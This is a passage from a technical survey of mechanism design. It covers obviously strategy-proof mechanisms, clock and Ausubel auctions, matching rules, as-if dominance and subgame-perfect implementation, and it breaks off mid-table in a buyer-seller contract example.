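If honesty is obviously dominant for an agent, it remains so when the agent sees more of the earlier moves. The agent then has fewer histories to consider at each decision, so the worst result of honesty cannot get worse and the best result of a lie cannot get better. Other agents who see more gain new plans, but these plans create no new paths through the tree. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, use this argument to show that a designer can always let agents see every earlier move in an OSP mechanism and keep it OSP.

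Ordinary dominance is more fragile, because new plans let the others react differently to the truth and to a lie. Nagel and Saitto express the cost as an inequality. Suppose honesty is dominant, and agent i can tell whether agent j told the truth or followed some other strategy s_j. Hold fixed the plans s_−ij of everyone else. Then

u_j(g(s_j, s′_i, s_−ij), θ_j) ≤ u_j(g(t_j(θ_j), s″_i, s_−ij), θ_j)

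for all plans s′_i and s″_i that agree with agent i's original plan up to the point where j deviates. The reasoning is the same as for Wang and Zheng's harmless disclosures. Agent i can follow s″_i if he sees the truth and s′_i if he sees the lie, and honesty has to be optimal against this combined plan too.

Dominance requires more comparisons when one bidder can see another's bid. In Ann's auction, where bids are whole numbers from 0 to 10, checking one lie against the truth takes 11 comparisons if Ben cannot see her bid, one for each bid he could make. If he can see it, the check takes 11 × 11 = 121, because any reply to the truth can be paired with any reply to the lie. Nagel and Saitto note that in a sealed second-price auction, revealing anything about a bidder's bid means that truthful bidding is no longer dominant.

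Their inequality still holds the other agents' plans fixed, whereas obvious dominance does not. This difference disappears when everyone sees every move. If an agent can either tell the truth or lie, the others can then distinguish every history after the truth from every history after the lie, so their plan can lead to the agent's worst continuation after the truth and best continuation after the lie. Dominance requires honesty to be optimal even against this plan, which is exactly what obvious dominance requires. Nagel and Saitto credit Mackenzie with the result that, if every information set contains a single history, a strategy is dominant if and only if it is obviously dominant. Chance moves must count as another player's moves here, or the lottery between 0 and 10 would be a counterexample. *Obvious Strategy-proofness with Respect to a Partition* (2024) states the consequence that a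 rule is OSP exactly when some fully visible tree makes honesty dominant for it.

Nagel and Saitto give a more general warning. Suppose honesty is dominant in a tree, but would not be obviously dominant if players could see every earlier move. Then as more of those moves are revealed, honesty must at some point stop being dominant and remain only an ex post equilibrium. So if no tree makes a rule OSP, every dominant-strategy mechanism for that rule must hide some earlier moves from players.

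### Rules that have an obviously dominant version

Li's main positive result concerns problems where each agent is either in or out of a chosen group, and cares only about this and money. The group might be the winner of an auction, the suppliers who receive a contract, or everybody if a community decides to build a bridge. Once a designer removes the unused branches, the OSP mechanisms for such problems are what Li calls personal-clock auctions. Each agent faces her own price for being in or out, and the price can only get worse for her. She can quit whenever it changes, and quitting always has the same known consequence for her. Prices may differ between agents and may respond to what the others do.

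Li (2019) corrected a detail of this theorem in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. When an agent has several ways of staying in, the original definition required one of these actions to guarantee that she wins. In Li's counterexample, an agent with a value between 0 and 2 first says whether her value is exactly 1. If it is, she gets the item at a price of 1 only if another agent's value is below 1. If it is not, she says whether her value is above 1, in which case she wins and pays 1, or below 1, in which case nobody wins. Answering truthfully is obviously dominant, but neither answer to the first question guarantees that she wins. The corrected definition requires only that she have some plan that guarantees winning. This does not change which rules are OSP, because her price can no longer change at such a point, and the designer could instead ask for her exact value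 at once.

Pycia and Troyan show that, without money, OSP mechanisms take the form of millipede games if agents may have any strict ranking of the outcomes they care about. On her turn, an agent can clinch some outcomes, meaning that she can choose one of them, receive it for certain, and leave the game. She may also be able to pass and wait for something better. Passing has to be safe, so if she loses the chance of an outcome that she could never clinch, the game must let her clinch everything she could have clinched before.

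Suppose agent 1 owns a and agent 2 owns b. Agent 1 can keep a, which ends the game, or pass. If she passes, agent 2 decides whether to keep b or swap. If agent 1 prefers b, passing gives her a at worst, which is all she can get by not passing. Serial dictatorship is an even simpler millipede game, because nobody ever needs to pass.

Pycia and Troyan find that in voting, where everybody cares about the same outcome and any strict ranking may occur, obvious dominance requires that either the first agent to move picks from the possible outcomes as a dictator, or only two outcomes are possible. With two outcomes, the mechanism can let each agent in turn either impose a particular one or pass the decision on.

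Obvious strategy-proofness is easier to achieve when preferences are single-peaked. In *All sequential allotment rules are obviously strategy-proof*, Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2023) study how to divide a fixed number of identical units among agents with single-peaked preferences over their own share. Sequential allotment rules start from guaranteed shares and adjust them step by step towards what the agents want. They are exactly the rules that are strategy-proof and efficient and under which, when an agent changes their own share by reporting differently, nobody else's share moves in the same direction.

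Suppose two gardeners divide four plots and start with two each. Gardener 1 says whether she wants more, fewer or exactly two. If she wants more, the organiser asks gardener 2 whether he would like to give one up. If he agrees, one plot changes hands and the organiser asks both of them whether to move another, stopping as soon as either says no. If gardener 1 wants fewer, they swap roles. If their favourite numbers are 4 and 1, they end up with 3 and 1. With a favourite of 4, gardener 1 gets at least two plots by asking for more and at most two by giving any other answer. Arribillaga and colleagues show how to build an OSP tree for every sequential allotment rule, so requiring obvious dominance rules out none of them.

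### Rules that have none

With two owners, top trading cycles is the swap described above. With three or more, Li proves that no tree makes it OSP. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 own a, b and c, and each likes their own object least, so the only uncertainty is how each ranks the other two. One of them has to reveal their ranking first. Suppose it is agent 1, and she prefers b to c.

If she is honest, agents 2 and 3 may want each other's objects, in which case they trade and she is left with a. If she pretends to prefer c, agent 3 may want a, in which case she gets c. The best result of lying is therefore better for her than the worst result of honesty. The same argument applies if agent 2 or agent 3 goes first, so no order of questions works. Allowing more rankings cannot help, because a tree that makes honesty obviously dominant for a set of types also does so for any subset.

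Top trading cycles withstands joint deviations in which every member of a group strictly gains, even though it is not OSP. Such protection is necessary for a rule to be OSP, but not sufficient. Wang and Zheng's staged version of top trading cycles makes honesty dominant but hides whom each owner names. Some such secrecy is unavoidable, because honesty cannot be dominant in any fully visible version.

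Stable matching has a similar problem. A match between students and schools is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance always produces a stable match, and honesty is dominant for the students. But a student who ranks her favourite school first may be rejected there and at her second choice too, whereas ranking the second choice first might get her in if other students submitted different lists. The list-based version is therefore not OSP. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed in 2018, as Pycia and Troyan report, that no staged version is OSP either, except in very restrictive environments. For example, if all schools rank the students identically, deferred acceptance gives the same result as serial dictatorship in that order, which is OSP. Peter Troyan found comparable exceptions for top trading cycles.

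### Agents who do not plan ahead

Under obvious dominance, an agent does not need to predict what others will do, but she must be able to plan all of her own future moves. At a price of 6, staying in the clock auction is safe only if she will leave at 10. Pycia and Troyan therefore vary how many of her own later moves an agent can plan. At each decision, she compares the worst result of the recommended action with the best result of any other action, allowing for any choice, including a mistake, at the moves she has not planned.

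The clock still passes the test if she plans only one move ahead. At a price of 6, she can stay and plan to leave at her next turn. She either wins at a price below 10 or gets nothing, which is also what she would get by leaving now. At her next turn, she can revise the plan and stay again. Pycia and Troyan prove that every personal-clock auction is simple in this sense, so the designer loses nothing here by allowing for bidders with shorter foresight.

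The same test excludes some complicated millipede games. In one such game, with two agents and 100 objects, an agent may be offered her second choice at her first move while she could still get her favourite. Passing is obviously dominant, but she may have to wait through dozens of moves before she gets another offer as good, so an agent who can plan only one move ahead cannot see that passing is safe.

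The strictest standard, strong obvious dominance, does not let her plan any later moves. The clock fails this standard because at a price of 6, staying could end with her winning at 14 if she stays too long, for a loss of 4. Leaving is not strongly obviously dominant either, since staying might win her the item at once for a gain of 4. The mechanisms that meet this standard are essentially menus. Each agent makes at most one choice that matters to her, and if the menu has three or more real alternatives, she gets the one she picks. A posted price is such a menu, and so is an agent's turn in a serial dictatorship. But if at least two bidders each have three or more possible values, no mechanism of this kind can always give the item to the bidder who values it most.

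### Chess, Sudoku and an easy game

Linchen Zhang argues in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* that comparing worst and best results can be a poor guide to what people find difficult. Suppose White can always force a win in chess. Any plan that does so is obviously dominant for White, because its worst result is a win and nothing is better than a win, but such a plan is hard to find. Pycia and Troyan used this example to motivate their stricter standards, which exclude chess.

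A Sudoku with a unique solution meets even the strictest of these standards. It has no opponent and no chance moves, and a player who enters one wrong digit fails no matter what she enters later. The correct digit is therefore never worse than a wrong one, even for a player who cannot plan ahead. The standards measure how much an agent must reason about other people and about her own future moves, but not how hard it is to find the right action.

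Zhang's other example is an easy game that fails the test. Two players each pick a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives her own number plus 20 times the other's. Raising her number by one always earns a player one more, so she should pick 10. But picking 10 could earn her as little as 10, while picking 0 could earn her as much as 200. Picking 10 is therefore not obviously dominant, and Zhang proves that no staged version of the game is OSP. The two neighbours deciding whether to plant trees were in a similar position, because each cared more about the other's choice than their own.

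The classification also depends on the factor by which the other player's number is multiplied, although this factor has no bearing on a player's choice, since raising her own number by one always adds exactly one to her payoff. With a factor of 1, there is an OSP version in which the players take turns raising their numbers by one and cannot resume after stopping. If both have reached 3, a player who goes on to 10 gets at least 10 + 3 = 13, and one who stops gets at most 3 + 10 = 13. With a factor of 20, going on to 10 guarantees her only 10 + 60 = 70, while stopping could give her 3 + 200 = 203.

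### Comparing neighbouring strategies

Zhang instead first specifies which strategies are neighbours, such as bids that differ by one. A strategy improves on another if it is at least as good in every case and strictly better in at least one. A mechanism is local improvement solvable if an agent who keeps moving to an improving neighbour until none remains always ends at a dominant strategy, wherever she starts.

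The sealed second-price auction passes this test. Suppose bids are whole numbers, a bidder values the item at 10, and the item stays unsold after a tie. Bids of 7 and 8 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is 7, in which case 8 wins with a gain of 3. Bids of 12 and 13 lead to different results only if the highest rival bid is 12, in which case 13 wins at a loss of 2. She therefore has to consider only one case for each step towards 10. To compare 10 directly with 13, she would have to consider rival bids of 10, 11 and 12.

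Many matching rules are also local improvement solvable. If students may have any strict ranking of schools and chance plays no role, swapping two adjacent schools on a student's list under a strategy-proof rule either leaves her assignment unchanged or moves her from one of those schools to the other. To choose their order, she only has to know which of the two she prefers. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles both qualify, provided that each such swap changes her assignment in at least one case. The number game qualifies because each step up adds one. Sudoku does not, because a player who corrects one of two wrong digits still gets nothing.

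In a game tree, the smallest change to a strategy is a change to one action at one information set. Chess fails for White under this definition, because fixing one mistake may not help if the plan contains another. A simpler game shows the same effect. A player can go right and receive 5, or go left and then choose between 10 and 0. Suppose she plans to go right, and to choose 0 if she is ever on the left. Changing only her first action lowers her payoff from 5 to 0, and changing only the later choice leaves it at 5, so she has to change both to get 10.

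Almost anyone would find the 10 in this small game, so a mechanism can fail Zhang's test and still be easy if there are few strategies to look through. The result also depends on which strategies count as neighbours. If every strategy is a neighbour of every other, the test is the same as ordinary dominance, and both chess and Sudoku pass for the player concerned. The test does not limit how many steps the agent may need.

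A bidder must also think of making these comparisons, and a form that asks for a single sealed bid doesn't suggest them. But in a clock auction, she repeatedly chooses between leaving now and leaving one step later. Zhang suggests that this may help people as much as obvious dominance does. In deferred acceptance, the effect of swapping two schools in a ranking follows from strategy-proofness, but a student may not be able to see it from the rules.

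### Continuing in the same way

*Local dominance* (Catonini and Xue, 2023) proposes a different local comparison, between actions at a single point in the tree. Suppose two bidders take turns raising the price, and a bidder who values the item at 10 faces a standing offer of 6. She can leave, or she can bid 7 and leave at her next turn. If her rival gives up after her bid, she wins and gains 3. If he continues, she leaves with nothing, the same as if she left now. She can see that bidding is better without planning the rest of the auction.

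As Zhang describes the 2026 version of this work, an action is locally dominant if it meets two conditions. Where the action ends the agent's part in the game, its worst result must be at least as good as the alternative's best result. Where the game continues, both actions must lead to the same outcome if the agent imagines continuing in the same way after either one. If every type has a locally dominant action at each point she reaches by choosing such actions, honesty is dominant overall.

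Catonini and Xue show that local dominance can support rules that are not OSP. In the 2020 version of their paper, they built a staged game that carries out top trading cycles under an earlier form of that idea.

Local dominance helps only in mechanisms with stages. When everyone moves once and simultaneously, it coincides with obvious dominance, so the sealed second-price auction and the one-shot number game both fail, while a Sudoku submitted as a finished grid still counts as simple. The meaning of continuing "in the same way" also depends on how the designer divides the game into stages and labels the actions, so two descriptions of the same procedure can give different results.

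## Truth-telling that is best only while others are truthful

When an organiser lets agents see more of each other's moves, honesty often stops being a dominant strategy and remains only an ex post equilibrium. Whether agents will be honest then depends on what they expect of each other. According to Nagel and Saitto, the organiser has to assume that the agents share an exact belief about everyone's strategies, and that an agent who is indifferent between several actions picks the one the others expect.

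Schummer and Velez (2019), in *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, show how the second assumption can fail in a second-price auction where bidders announce their bids in turn. The last bidder bids her value unless an earlier bid exceeds it, in which case she bids zero. She loses nothing by bidding zero, but doing so can lower the winner's price, so an earlier bidder may gain by bidding above her own value. In an extreme case, nobody values the item above 10, the first bidder always bids 11, and the others respond by bidding zero. The first bidder gets the item for free, and anyone who outbid her would have to pay 11. Nobody can gain by deviating, whatever the values are, so this is also an ex post equilibrium. The seller earns nothing, and the item may go to the bidder who values it least.

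### Clinching units as the price rises

The Vickrey auction extends the second-price rule to sales of several identical items. The items go to the bidders who value them most, and each winner pays what her participation costs the others. Nagel and Saitto show that no tree makes this rule OSP if at least two bidders may want more than one item. An organiser who wants honesty to be dominant must therefore hide some moves from bidders.

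Lawrence Ausubel designed a staged version in *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects* (2004). The auctioneer calls out a rising price, and each bidder says how many items she wants at that price. She can lower this number later but not raise it. When the other bidders together want fewer items than are for sale, she "clinches" the difference and buys those items at the current price. The auction ends when total demand no longer exceeds supply.

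Ausubel's example is loosely based on a sale of radio spectrum in the United States. Five bidders compete for five identical licences, and each can win at most three. Their values, in millions of dollars, are:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First licence | 123 | 75 | 125 | 85 | 45 |
| Second licence | 113 | 5 | 125 | 65 | 25 |
| Third licence | 103 | 3 | 49 | 7 | 5 |

An honest bidder asks for every licence that is worth more to her than the current price. The later stages of the auction then look like this:

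| Price | A | B | C | D | E | Total demand | Newly clinched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | None |
| 65 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 | One by A |
| 75 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | One by A, one by C |
| 85 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | One by A, one by C |

At a price of 65, A's rivals want only four of the five licences, so A is certain to win one and buys it at that price. A eventually pays 65 + 75 + 85 = 225 for three licences, and C pays 75 + 85 = 160 for two. These are the Vickrey payments. Without A, two of A's three licences would have gone to D, who values them at 85 and 65, and the third to B, who values it at 75.

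Suppose the auctioneer instead charged the closing price for every licence. If A bid honestly, it would pay 3 × 85 = 255 for licences worth 339, a gain of 84. If A cut its demand to two at a price of 75, the auction would end at once, and A would pay 150 for licences worth 236, a gain of 86. So A would do better by asking for less than it wants. With clinching, A gains 114 by bidding honestly and only 96 by cutting its demand, because dropping the third licence does not lower the price of the other two.

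### When bidders can see each other's demands

Ausubel considers auctions that reveal all individual demands, only total demand, or only whether the auction is still running. In the last case, honest bidding is a dominant strategy. A bidder's clinching prices depend on her rivals' demands, and she cannot influence those demands because her rivals learn nothing about hers while the auction continues. She can only decide at what price to stop asking for each item, and she wants to stop when the price reaches the item's value to her.

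This argument fails if her rivals can see her demand. Suppose two items are for sale, and a bidder values her first at 4 and her second at 2. Her only rival plans to ask for both items until she asks for one, and then to ask for one himself at the next price. If she is honest, she lowers her demand to one item at a price of 2. He lowers his at 3, so she wins an item at that price and gains 1. If she asks for only one item from the start, he lowers his demand at a price of 1, and she gains 3. If he could not see her demand, he would have to fix in advance the price at which he lowers his own, and she would gain nothing by lying.

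When demands are visible, Ausubel uses a standard called ex post perfect equilibrium. It requires honesty to be a best reply to honesty from every point in the tree onwards, including points that are reached only after somebody has lied. In symbols,

u_i(g(h, t_i(θ_i), t_−i(θ_−i)), θ_i) ≥ u_i(g(h, s_i, t_−i(θ_−i)), θ_i)

for every agent i, every history h, every type profile θ and every strategy s_i. Ordinary ex post equilibrium requires this only at the root. The stronger version needs a definition of honesty after a lie. Here, a bidder who has lied asks for the number of items she really wants at the current price, or for the closest number that the rules still allow.

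Ausubel originally claimed that honest bidding meets this standard, but Okamoto (2018), in a comment also titled *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, found a counterexample. The problem was the rule for allocating leftover items when demand suddenly falls below supply. Okamoto changed the auction to restore the result.

Such a rule can cause trouble after a bidder makes a mistake. Suppose two items are for sale and two bidders each ask for both at a price of 5, although one of them values a first item at 7 and a second at only 1. Her rival values each item at 6. At a price of 6, he honestly drops out and she honestly asks for one item, which leaves one over. If a fair lottery between the two assigns it, she has an even chance of having to pay 6 for a second item worth 1 to her, so her expected payoff is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. If she instead asks for nothing and the auctioneer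 gives each bidder one of the two leftover items, she gets the one item she wants and gains 1. Ausubel (2018), in a reply under the same title, notes that details this small in a rationing rule can determine whether honesty is optimal in a staged auction.

Even with a sound rationing rule, bidders may settle on another equilibrium. In another of Ausubel's examples, two bidders compete for two items. One values a first item at 4 and a second at 2, and the other values them at 3 and 1. If both are honest, each wins one item, and they pay 1 and 2 respectively. But if each asks for only one item from the start, the auction ends immediately and both pay nothing. Neither would gain by asking for two items, because the rival would keep asking for one until the price was higher than a second item is worth to the bidder asking for two.

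The sealed Vickrey auction has a similar equilibrium, but that one relies on bids that honest bids dominate. When bidders can see demands, asking for too little is not necessarily dominated, because a rival might reward it. Ausubel therefore assumes that bidders do not know each other's values and that every non-increasing list of values up to some maximum is possible. Honest bidding is then the only outcome that survives repeated deletion of dominated strategies. The deletion starts at the highest possible price, where nobody can react, and works backwards one price at a time. A bidder who reasons this way must trust her rivals to do the same, through as many steps as there are prices.

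### Honesty that looks dominant

Nagel and Saitto propose a standard between dominance and ex post equilibrium that relies less on such reasoning. Call a plan coarse if it depends only on the agent's own type and her own earlier moves, plus whatever she cannot help noticing because her options depend on it. An agent with a coarse plan does not react to anything else she sees. A tree is an as-if dominant strategy mechanism if it meets two conditions:

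- Each agent has a strategy that is optimal against every combination of coarse plans by the others.
- Every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium.

The first condition is meant for an agent who forgets that others may react to her. To her, the tree looks as if it had a dominant strategy. Nothing she observes during the game will reveal her mistake, because every history she can reach is consistent with some combination of coarse plans. The second condition is meant for more sophisticated agents, who have no reason to deviate even if they suspect that some others are less sophisticated. Every dominant-strategy mechanism meets both conditions.

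The open-outcry English auction is as-if dominant but not dominant. If a bidder's rivals do not react to how she bids, she should make the smallest offer that can put her in the lead, and stop when that offer would exceed her value. But suppose she values the item at 10, and her only rival plans to quit if she opens with a jump to 5 but otherwise to keep bidding up to 10. She then gains 5 by jumping and little or nothing by raising in small steps. Nagel and Saitto see the classification as justifying the common practice of modelling English auctions as sealed second-price auctions.

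The ultimatum game over a dollar is not as-if dominant. A responder with a coarse plan accepts every offer or rejects every offer, so the proposer's best strategy against such plans is to demand the whole dollar. The responder loses nothing by rejecting an offer of zero, so accepting only positive offers is optimal. If both players use these strategies, both get nothing, and the proposer would have done better to offer a cent.

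Ann's auction also fails the second condition, because Ben can bid just below her at no cost to himself.

The Ausubel auction with visible demands meets both conditions, but later ascending auctions for several different goods do not. Nagel and Saitto's standard does not protect an honest bidder from a rival who punishes honesty. They recommend it only for people who interact occasionally. When the same firms meet repeatedly, as in government procurement, openness can help them collude. The classification can depend on how the analyst labels the actions, since the labels determine which plans count as the same behaviour at different histories.

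### What an online auction can show

Clock auctions require all bidders to be present at the same time, which is impractical for a site that runs hundreds of thousands of small auctions a year. Online auctions therefore let people bid at any time before a deadline. Nagel and Saitto ask how much such a site can tell a bidder about the bids it has already received if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For honest bidding to remain a dominant strategy, the site can reveal only the reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell. As-if dominance lets the site reveal much more, as long as it doesn't reveal whether anyone has bid at least some amount β until the selling price is certain to be at least β.

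Suppose a site has received bids of 30, 50 and 80, so the price is 50. If it shows the bids of 30 and 50 to a newcomer who values the item at 40, she cannot change the price by bidding less than 50, and she risks winning at a loss if she bids more. But if the site also reveals that somebody has bid at least 60, she can safely bid just under 60 and raise the winner's price by almost 10. The leading bidder could have avoided this by bidding 59 instead of 80. With that disclosure, bidding honestly is no longer a best reply to every strategy that costs the newcomer nothing.

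Nagel and Saitto prove that no as-if dominant auction of this kind can be more transparent than eBay's, which hides only the winning bid. Hiding it also protects bidders against sellers who bid on their own items under another name. A fake bid works like a higher reserve price. If the reserve price is already optimal and the bidders' values are independent draws from a distribution that meets a standard regularity condition, the seller cannot expect to gain from one. This assumes that each bidder visits the site once, that they don't all visit at the same time, and that they bid their values. If the site revealed more, a fake bid would sometimes benefit the seller.

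### When the truth would send a false signal

Some public authorities also reveal earlier reports while people are still submitting theirs. Schummer and Velez mention Wake County, North Carolina, where parents can see summaries of the school preferences submitted so far, and towns in Estonia that publish individual families' kindergarten preferences online.

In the sequential second-price auction, bidders had a reason to lie because the rule is bossy, meaning that a bidder can change another's payoff without changing her own. A rule is non-bossy if

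u_i(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_i) = u_i(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_i) implies u_j(f(θ_i, θ_−i), θ_j) = u_j(f(θ′_i, θ_−i), θ_j)

for all agents i and j and all types. An agent who can lie at no cost to herself then does not affect anybody else either. One might expect honesty to be safe in any sequential version of a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule. When agents know each other's preferences, all subgame-perfect equilibria do give everyone the same payoffs as honesty. Schummer and Velez show that this can fail when they do not.

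The example uses the uniform rule, which divides a fixed amount of a good among people who each have a favourite amount and want to get as close to it as possible. If they want more than there is in total, the rule sets a common maximum, and everyone gets the smaller of this maximum and their favourite amount. If they want less, it sets a common minimum instead. This rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy.

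Suppose four agents divide four units and report their favourite amounts publicly, one after another. Agent 1's favourite amount is 2, 2.5 or 3, with equal probability. Agents 3 and 4 each want 2 if agent 1 wants 2, and otherwise they want nothing. Agent 2 wants 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the others want. There is an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, with two exceptions:

- Agent 1 reports 2.5 if she wants 3.
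- Agent 2 reports 2 if agent 1 has reported 3, whatever he really wants.

In this equilibrium, nobody expects agent 1 to report 3. If she does, agent 2 concludes that she wants 2 and reported 3 by mistake. He then expects agents 3 and 4 to ask for 2 each. That would make the common maximum 1, so he would get 1 unit whether he reported 1 or 2, and he sees no harm in reporting 2.

But if agent 1 really wants 3, and agents 3 and 4 want nothing, then agent 2's exaggeration matters. The table shows how much agent 1 gets in that case.

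| Agent 2's favourite amount | Agent 1 honestly reports 3 | Agent 1 reports 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 therefore strictly prefers to lie. If she told the truth, agent 2 would draw a false conclusion about what the remaining agents want. His mistake would also hurt him, since he would get 2 units when he wants only 1.

This is a sequential equilibrium, and it passes stricter tests of whether agents' beliefs after unexpected moves are reasonable. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, so the organiser cannot be sure which of the two will occur.

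Schummer and Velez also give conditions that rule out such equilibria. If the order of reports is fixed and known, it is enough that every combination of individually possible types can occur. The example violates this condition because agent 1 never wants 3 when agent 3 wants 2. Under the condition, every sequential equilibrium gives all agents the payoffs they would get if everyone were honest, and honesty is a best reply for each agent.

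The proof starts with the agent who reports last. Honesty is optimal for her, so any other optimal report gives her the same payoff. Because the rule is non-bossy, that report also gives everyone else the same payoff. Earlier agents can therefore treat her as honest. The condition ensures that no earlier report, even an unexpected one, can make them rule out her true type. The same argument applies to the agent before her, and so on.

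When agents report in random order and cannot see who made the earlier reports, they can also be wrong about whose report they have seen. Suppose three of four agents always want at least 2.5 of the 8 available units, and the fourth usually wants none. If the first report is 3, the other high-demand agents may attribute it to the fourth agent, conclude that the good will be scarce anyway, and exaggerate. An agent who wants 3 and reports first would then prefer to report 2.9. To rule this out, Schummer and Velez require that all agents have the same set of possible types, that every combination of these types is possible, and that nobody's payoff changes when the others swap their reports.

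The condition on joint types is mild when the agents are strangers, since it holds as long as every combination of types has some positive probability, however small. It fails if one agent is certain that two others want the same thing, as siblings might, or opposite things, as competitors might.

### Picking objects one at a time

In *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov design staged procedures for assigning objects such as school places. Each agent picks an object from a personal menu. If others' later choices mean that she cannot keep it, she picks again from a smaller menu without it. At the end, each agent receives the last object she picked. Being honest means picking one's favourite from each menu, and agents have a clear reason to do so because any pick may be final. They also do not have to rank every option in advance, which helps in places like China and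 Brazil, where university applicants face thousands of programmes.

Not every strategy-proof rule works this way. Suppose agent 1 always gets a, and agent 2 gets whichever of b and c agent 1 prefers. If agent 1 likes a best, she picks it first. To learn how she ranks b and c, the organiser would have to offer her another menu, but then she could no longer get a.

Bó and Hakimov call the condition that excludes such deadlocks monotonic discoverability. For any allocation and any list of rankings for which the rule would choose a different allocation, at least one agent must be certain to lose the object she has, however the agents rank the objects they like less than their own. The organiser can then take the object away from this agent and ask her to pick again. If a rule never gives anyone an object they like less than nothing, it has a pick-an-object version exactly when it meets this condition.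 Honest picking is a perfect ex post equilibrium of such a version exactly when the rule is also strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles meet both conditions, although neither is OSP in general. If a rule is OSP and non-bossy, it has a pick-an-object version in which honesty is dominant.

In deferred acceptance, very little information is enough to stop honesty from being a dominant strategy. Honesty is dominant if students learn only of their own rejections and cannot tell how far the procedure has advanced. In the version that Nagel and Saitto study, students see their own provisional result after every round. Suppose schools a, b, c and d have one place each. School a ranks Kim above Jo and Jo above Lee, while b ranks Lee above Kim and Kim above Jo. Kim applies to b first and then to a. Lee applies to a first and plans to try d if a rejects him in round 1, but b if a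 rejects him in round 2.

Jo likes b best, then a, then c. If she is honest, b rejects her in round 1, and she takes Lee's place at a in round 2. Lee then takes Kim's place at b, Kim takes Jo's place at a, and Jo ends up at c. If Jo applies to a first, Lee loses his place in round 1 and goes to d, and Jo keeps her place at a. She gains by lying because Lee's next application depends on the round in which a rejects him. Nagel and Saitto prove that this version is nevertheless as-if dominant, and that honesty is each student's only as-if dominant strategy.

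### What the weaker standard saves

Computer scientists who study auctions often settle for ex post equilibrium, which *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* calls the standard notion of truthfulness. One reason is that the rule's direct mechanism, which would make honesty dominant, requires each bidder to report a whole type, and that report can be extremely long. Rubinstein and colleagues show that an organiser who insists on dominance sometimes cannot avoid such heavy communication.

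In their construction, Alice and Bob divide an even number m of items equally. Alice values one particular half of the items at 4, the remaining half at 1, and any other half at 0. In every possible split, Bob values one half at 5 and the other at 0. The rule maximises total value, so it splits the items the way Alice wants and gives Bob the half he prefers. With 20 items there are 92,378 possible splits, so Bob would need 92,378 yes-or-no answers, or bits, to describe his preferences in full. Alice can name her split in 17 bits, and Bob can then choose a half with one bit.

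If Alice also has to say which half she prefers, Bob could plan to always take that half, and she would then gain by naming the other one. The organiser can prevent this by asking her only for the split. Any false split gives her 0 whatever Bob does, so honesty is her dominant strategy, and the procedure stays short.

This solution no longer works if there are two separate sets of 20 items and Alice adds up her values from both. Alice uses 34 bits to name a split of each set, and Bob uses 2 bits to choose a half of each. Bob can plan to leave her the worse half of each set if she is honest, which gives her 1 + 1 = 2, but the better half of the first set if she lies about the second, which gives her 4 + 0 = 4. Handling the sets one after the other does not help, because Bob can make his choice in the second set depend on what she said about the first.

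Rubinstein and colleagues prove that any dominant-strategy mechanism for this rule, whatever sequence of questions it uses, needs communication that grows exponentially with m, whereas an honest ex post equilibrium needs communication that grows only in proportion to m. No rule can have a more than exponential gap, because an organiser can always turn a staged procedure into a single simultaneous round with at most an exponential increase in communication, and in a simultaneous round the two standards are equivalent.

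The gap depends on which preferences are possible, and Bob's follow a very specific pattern here. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* considers auctions with two bidders who may value bundles of items in any way, as long as extra items never make a bundle worse. If such an auction has an honest ex post equilibrium, the organiser can make honesty dominant with about three times as much communication, plus two bits per item.

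## Trees that punish lies through later moves

A game tree can make honesty a dominant strategy, or even just an ex post equilibrium, only if the rule it implements is strategy-proof, and many rules that people want are not. Suppose a buyer and a seller sign a contract before they know whether the product will be worth 14 or 10 to the buyer, and they want the price to equal that value. Both will see the value on delivery, but a court will not, so the contract can base the price only on what they report. If the price depends on the buyer's report alone, a buyer who values the product at 14 gains 4 by reporting 10.

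Moore and Repullo (1988), in *Subgame Perfect Implementation*, show how to make honesty optimal in such cases. They assume that agents know each other's types although the organiser does not, and they let a later mover challenge a lie. Honesty is not a dominant strategy in their mechanisms, because it is best only if the others respond sensibly at every later move.

### Equilibrium at every move

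In Moore and Repullo's trees, agents see all earlier moves, though several of them may move at once. Every history therefore starts a smaller game of its own, called a subgame. Since agents know the whole type profile θ, their strategies can depend on all of it. A list of strategies s is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at θ if

u_i(g(h, s_i, s_−i), θ_i) ≥ u_i(g(h, s′_i, s_−i), θ_i)

for every agent i, every strategy s′_i and every history h that does not end the game. Nash equilibrium requires this only at the root, so it allows an agent to threaten something she would never carry out. A tree implements a rule f in subgame-perfect equilibrium if, at every θ, all such equilibria lead to f(θ).

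### A buyer, a seller and a test

Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through an example by Oliver Hart and John Moore for the contract above:

1. The buyer announces 14 or 10. If he announces 14, he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he announces 10, the seller can accept this, in which case he pays 10, or challenge it.
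3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys, the seller gets the fine as well as the price. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 too, and a fair lottery decides who gets the good.

Here is what each of them ends up with if the buyer announces 10, counting half a chance of the good as half its value:

| After the announcement of 10 | Value 14: buyer | Value 14: seller | Value 10: buyer | Value 10: seller |
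|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller accepts it | 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Seller challenges, buyer buys at 6 | −1 | 15 | −5 | 15 |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −2 | −2 | −4 | −4 |

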